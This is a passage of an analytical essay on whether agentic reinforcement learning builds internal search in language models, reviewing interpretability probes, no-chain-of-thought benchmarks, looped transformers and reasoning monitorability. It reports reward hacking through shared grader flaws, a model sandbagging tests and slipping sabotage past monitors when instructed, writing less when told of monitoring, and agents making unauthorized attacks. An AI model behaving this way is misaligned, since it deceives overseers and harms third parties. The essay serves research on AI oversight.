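That shared routine might still involve planning. Suppose the model has to cancel an order and the cancellation tool requires an order number. The model can look for a tool that returns order numbers, see that this tool requires a customer number, and work backwards until it reaches something it already has. Without such a method, it might need to store a separate chain of tools for each kind of request, which would make *N* large, as it is for the mazes. Alternatively, the tools' names may make the next step so obvious that simple associations are enough. We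 can't tell from the number of environments which of these happens inside the model.

### What if many graders have the same flaw?

A flaw in a grader can also reduce the effective variety of training. Suppose a developer has 1,000 repositories, each with a different bug, and the later history of 50 of them is still accessible. A model that learns to look there can copy the real fix and earn a reward on all 50 tasks, whereas knowledge that helps to repair only one repository earns a reward on one. On Minniti and colleagues' account, a network would probably learn the trick of copying first.

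Adding environments makes this worse if they have the same flaw. Expanding the collection tenfold to 10,000 repositories, with the same proportion of faulty ones, would make it look ten times as varied. But the trick would then work on 500 tasks and earn ten times as much reward. Adding environments from independent sources is safer, because a trick that works with one grader is less likely to work with the others.

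Synthetic environments are especially vulnerable to this problem, since one model may write many of the graders. In *Agent-World*, a single language model built the databases and wrote the tasks and scoring rules. Any mistake it makes repeatedly could affect hundreds of environments. Testing whether an agent can solve each task might not reveal the mistake, because the test agent might succeed by exploiting it.

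Barber and Denain report that models have become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year, although it remains a top concern for developers. Their interviews do not show what proportion of environments share a flaw. This matters for the 2019 argument because, if most environments had the same flaw, a model could use one stored rule in place of many of the policies that the tasks were supposed to require.

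### Is agentic training as varied as web text?

The published collections of agentic tasks are tiny compared with web text, even the 8 million pages used for GPT-2. Dong and colleagues used 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, after supervised training on 40,000 example trajectories.

Commercial collections could be much larger. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If all of it went on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, which is fewer than the number of pages in GPT-2's training data.

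Neither number is *N*. Thousands of office tasks may need few policies if they all come down to finding a record and updating it, just as web pages may if they differ mostly in topic. Still, each task may require more of the model than a page does, because the model has to do the work instead of predicting an account of it.

The amount of training matters too, since the 2019 equation divides it by *N*. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit of selection per attempt. In the main experiments by He and colleagues, models made about 2 million attempts at 10,240 tasks, which gives at most 200 bits per task. Pretraining scores a model on trillions of tokens and can supply far more selection in total. If agentic training started from random weights, it could supply few bits for storing a separate response to each task, and under the equation, run-time optimization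 would have the advantage at a much smaller *N*. In practice, agentic training starts from a pretrained model that already has many facts and habits, and strengthening one of those habits may take far fewer bits than building a search procedure.

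## What should be expected inside models as agentic training broadens?

If strengthening an old habit takes fewer bits than building a search procedure, broader agentic training might give models more habits and no more search. But a habit can itself be a way of searching, such as writing down two possible fixes for a bug and testing both. This leaves at least three predictions about models trained in many environments:

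| Prediction | What interpretability should show | What behaviour should show |
|---|---|---|
| Search inside the forward pass | Internal estimates of how good several options are, and a different choice when researchers change an estimate | Good results on unfamiliar puzzles even when the model must answer at once |
| Search in written reasoning and tool use | Internal activity that mostly supports the next step, with the plan stored in the text | Alternatives, checks and backtracking in the text, and much worse results without it |
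| A wider stock of heuristics | Separate mechanisms for different tools and situations | Good results in familiar settings, and errors when a familiar cue misleads |

A model could fit all three descriptions to some degree. When an agent writes out three ways to repair a program, heuristics probably suggested them, and the model may do some of the comparing in the forward pass before it writes its choice. The predictions differ on what will produce most of the improvement.

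### Why is it easier to search in writing?

A standard transformer with 60 layers performs 60 sequential steps per forward pass. Later positions can read the results of earlier ones, but only from lower layers, so the chain can't exceed 60 steps. But each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so after writing 1,000 tokens, the model can have completed a chain of up to 60,000 steps. In the 2019 model, this would raise the cap on run-time optimization.

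In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if its components can count how many of their inputs are on. Most theorists believe that this class excludes some simple tasks, such as tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, but nobody has proved it.

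In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time, if they can write intermediate steps and the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length. These problems include tracking the cups and finding the shortest route through a network.

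These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so a 60-layer model may still handle ten swaps. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them. Frydenlund's models failed to learn a path-star solution that he had proved they could represent. The extra power also doesn't have to be used for search, since column addition benefits from serial steps too.

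Comparing options can also take few steps. A shallow circuit can find the largest of 1,000 numbers by making all the comparisons at once. Fixed depth mainly limits how far a model can follow the consequences of each option, especially when each consequence depends on the one before.

### Can models compare candidates without writing?

A small experiment posted on a forum tested this on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each option consisted of a position and a shuffled list of digits, and the model had to find the option with the largest digit in the given position. For example:

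- A: position 2 in the list 3, 1, 2
- B: position 1 in the list 2, 3, 1
- C: position 3 in the list 1, 2, 3

The values are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is C. Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. Neither could do the task when they had to answer with a single letter and the instructions came after the list. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, probably because it could work out each value while reading that option.

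The order matters because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If the model writes, it can evaluate five options one at a time, at five positions, with a single copy of the machinery for evaluating them. To evaluate five remembered options side by side at a single position, it would need five copies.

The experiment took only a day, and the prompts were not carefully tuned. The models also struggled to calculate even one value when the instructions came last, so their failure may have had little to do with comparing values.

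Newer models do much better without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, tested OpenAI's latest flagship model on 37 sets of tasks from *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without a chain of thought. In most of them, the model had to give its answer as a single token. These are some of the results:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
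|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

Astra could follow chains of up to ten lookups perfectly. It improved much less on sudoku and KenKen, which people often solve by trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it fails. The chess score could come from internal look-ahead like that of Leela Chess Zero's network, from stored patterns or from both.

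Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. In a standard transformer, such tokens provide more positions for working in parallel without lengthening the chain of layers between question and answer. This could help a model that evaluates several candidates at once, or one that calculates separate parts of a sum.

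The post also estimates Astra's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes without written reasoning. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate depends heavily on assumptions. Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets of tasks, so the usual method gives an implausible 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of very long tasks, and assuming Astra fails them all, reduces this to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra has nearly mastered gives 9 minutes. It is much clearer that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 than by how much, since it did at least as well on 33 of the 37 sets.

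These results weaken the case for expecting nearly all progress to come from written reasoning. That case looked stronger before Astra's release. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, attributed most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. It found that task-completion horizons without written reasoning had grown about half as fast as those for software agents that could use it.

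### What if the model can repeat its layers?

Redwood Research had also warned that a large change in architecture could immediately remove the difference between written and unwritten reasoning. Such a change may have begun, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that part of Astra uses recurrent depth. In this design, also called a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model writes anything.

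This matters for Vendrov's objection to recursive search in transformers, because a looped transformer can run the same layer more than once within a forward pass. One copy of a search step could then extend a plan further on each loop. If the number of loops is fixed, Merrill and Sabharwal's limit for fixed depth still applies, but the model gets more steps without more weights.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI has not published enough detail to show how much looping contributed to Astra's scores. Larger scale, better data or more reinforcement learning might explain the gains instead. Still, the argument that search will stay in the text because forward passes are shallow is weaker for looped models.

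### What do agents represent before they act?

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how written reasoning changes a model's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a full map of a grid with walls and had it move to a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

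Probes were trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it started reasoning. The best general probe identified about 75% of squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids, but it often missed walls. The model seems to have a coarse map of the grid, though the map may be more detailed than the probe could recover.

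After the model had written its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, but the probe predicted the first five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

We would expect roughly this shift if the model searches in the text it writes. Once the text contains a route, the model can reread it instead of keeping all of it in its activations at the last position. But a model that hasn't searched could also show this shift, because just before writing a move, it only needs to represent that move.

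Arghal and colleagues also tested for causal evidence by replacing the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer at the positions they had probed did not affect the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced it in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or immediately before it wrote the move. The model may therefore not have used the information the probes detected to choose its moves.

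The agent's behaviour also suggests that it relies on heuristics. When a grid contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent still reached the goal in about 99% of attempts.

### Do agents choose the options they rate highest?

Search requires a link between how good an option seems and whether the model chooses it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested this link in GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models. One task was to cross a small grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The other was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product matching a description.

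In the grid, they defined the value of a move by the shortest remaining route on the part of the map the agent had seen. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the rewards. They then trained simple probes to predict from the model's activity which option had the higher value. These were the results when they compared the probes with the models' choices:

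| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| WebShop | 40–44% of decisions | 8–13% |

The researchers conclude that the models represent the values of actions but often don't use them. If so, the models have one part of a search, evaluating options, but don't reliably do another, choosing between options based on those evaluations.

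The probes may overstate what the models calculate. Researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, and the models' activity contained a nearly perfect record of the squares seen so far. A probe could learn to calculate a value from that record even if the model never does. The probes still worked when a wall forced a detour, so they weren't simply measuring the straight-line distance to the goal, but they could have used other shortcuts.

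Interventions give somewhat better evidence. Changing activity along the direction that the probe read had little consistent effect. Luo and colleagues got better results by changing activity according to how it normally differs between better and worse options. This raised the largest model's average reward in WebShop from 0.36 to 0.45 out of 1, and the smallest model's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%. But they derived the grid intervention from pairs of maps that differed in whether one square was free or blocked, so it may have changed the model's representation of the map instead of its estimate of how good each move was.

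This comes close to the test of internal comparison that nobody ran on Claude's rhymes. It suggests that value estimates play some causal role, but it does not show that the models produced those estimates by simulating what would happen after each action.

### How much can interpretability explain?

The grid and the simulated shop are much simpler than the real web. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on live websites. They gave the model a list of possible actions for each page, but about a third of the 2,071 actions it produced weren't on the list. For example, when the task was to find a Tesla on a car dealer's site, the model produced an action for typing into a search box that didn't exist.

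This looks like a heuristic that works on most shopping sites. A probe could often detect such an error before the model wrote anything. Given an invented action and a valid one, it rated the invented one as more suspicious 80% of the time. Changing the model's activity along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the valid actions. The correction was much less effective when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format.

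The researchers had much less success finding the cause. The best intervention on particular attention heads and layers fixed only 8.9% of the errors. The model also relied on different parts of the prompt at different times. In half the valid steps, it had used the same page element earlier and could recover the name from its record of past actions, even when the researchers corrupted the current list.

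Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current tools can detect and change an agent's decision without explaining how the agent made it. Failing to find search is therefore limited evidence that it is absent. An agent could spread its comparison of options over many components or several steps of a task, and standard methods would probably miss it. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a forum essay written mostly in 2022, goes further and argues that the idea of looking for search inside networks is so unclear that it may not be worth pursuing.

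Neither success on long tasks nor the unauthorized actions reported in 2026 can show whether a model has learned to optimize internally. AISI, the UK government's AI security institute, found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. An agent could produce such a series of actions by searching internally, by planning in writing or by responding to each result with a familiar next step.

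### Can researchers still see the search in the text?

Written reasoning is the easiest place to look for search, but it may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors.

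Merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less, according to its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* In a later revision of the card, OpenAI (2026) emphasized that it measures reasoning about grading and monitoring only when the model writes it down. This measure can't detect the same considerations inside a forward pass.

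A decline in monitorability doesn't necessarily mean that search has moved into the forward pass. Astra might need less text because it can do more in each pass, as its scores without written reasoning suggest. Or it might do as much reasoning in writing but leave out revealing details. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to greater capability, not changes in architecture, which fits both explanations.

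OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning in unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is consistent with the fact that a model has to write down intermediate results in some form when a plan is too long to work out in one forward pass. Written reasoning also helped investigators of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that losing access to the written reasoning would have greatly undermined his team's investigation.

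Researchers could test whether the search a model writes out determines what it does by editing that text. Suppose an agent has written that one repair would take two steps and another would take five. Researchers could swap the numbers, leave everything else the same and see whether the agent switches to the other repair. If it doesn't, the written comparison may only justify a choice the agent had already made.

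### Does agentic training build search or only select it?

Pretraining may already supply everything that written search needs. Web text includes examples of people proposing ideas, checking results and admitting mistakes, and a model that has learned to predict such text can produce it. Agentic training would then only have to make the model do these things more often and combine them at the right times.

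This would take very little selection. If a pretrained model checks its answer in one attempt out of 1,000, making it check almost every time takes about 10 bits of selection. Laboratories prefer tasks that the model can already sometimes solve, and Hou and colleagues found that supervised training on enough recorded attempts can match reinforcement learning. Both facts also suggest that training mostly strengthens existing behaviour.

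Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the same could happen inside a forward pass. If a model already represents which action is better, agentic training may only need to strengthen the connection between that information and the choice. This could produce more internal selection without teaching the model any new way to evaluate options. This is speculative, since the probes may overestimate what the models represent.

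However, training a model to act can also build new machinery if it repeatedly selects from what the model produces. The Sokoban agent learned to form and revise plans without any pretraining on text, although its recurrent network made this easier. In Wang and colleagues' route-finding experiments, the model learned from new paths that it had found itself.

Suppose a useful search procedure combines ten habits, each of which appears independently in one attempt out of 100. All ten would appear together once in 10²⁰ attempts, so training would never find the complete procedure by chance. But if each habit is useful by itself, training can strengthen them one at a time. Each takes about 6.6 bits, for a total of 66. Training would be selecting among existing parts at every step, even though the pretrained model would never have produced the complete procedure.

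If the habits help only in combination, training won't strengthen any of them individually. Hubinger and colleagues raised this problem of reachability. Broader agentic training might help, because some environments may reward one or two of the habits on their own. A coding task might reward testing a fix, while a web task might reward going back after a dead end. Adding environments does not help if none of them rewards just one or two habits, or if they all reward the same shortcut.

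The most likely of the three predictions seems to be that models will search more in written reasoning and tool use as training broadens, using a larger stock of heuristics to choose what to try. This requires the fewest new mechanisms, and tools let a model test an option without having to predict the result. Search within a forward pass is harder to rule out than it was before Astra, especially if developers use looping more.

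Researchers could test the role of agentic training by repeating Luo and colleagues' measurements on the same model before and after that training. If the probes do no better but the model chooses the option with the higher value more often, training has mostly connected parts the model already had. If the probes also improve, particularly in unfamiliar environments, training has probably taught the model something new about evaluating its options.
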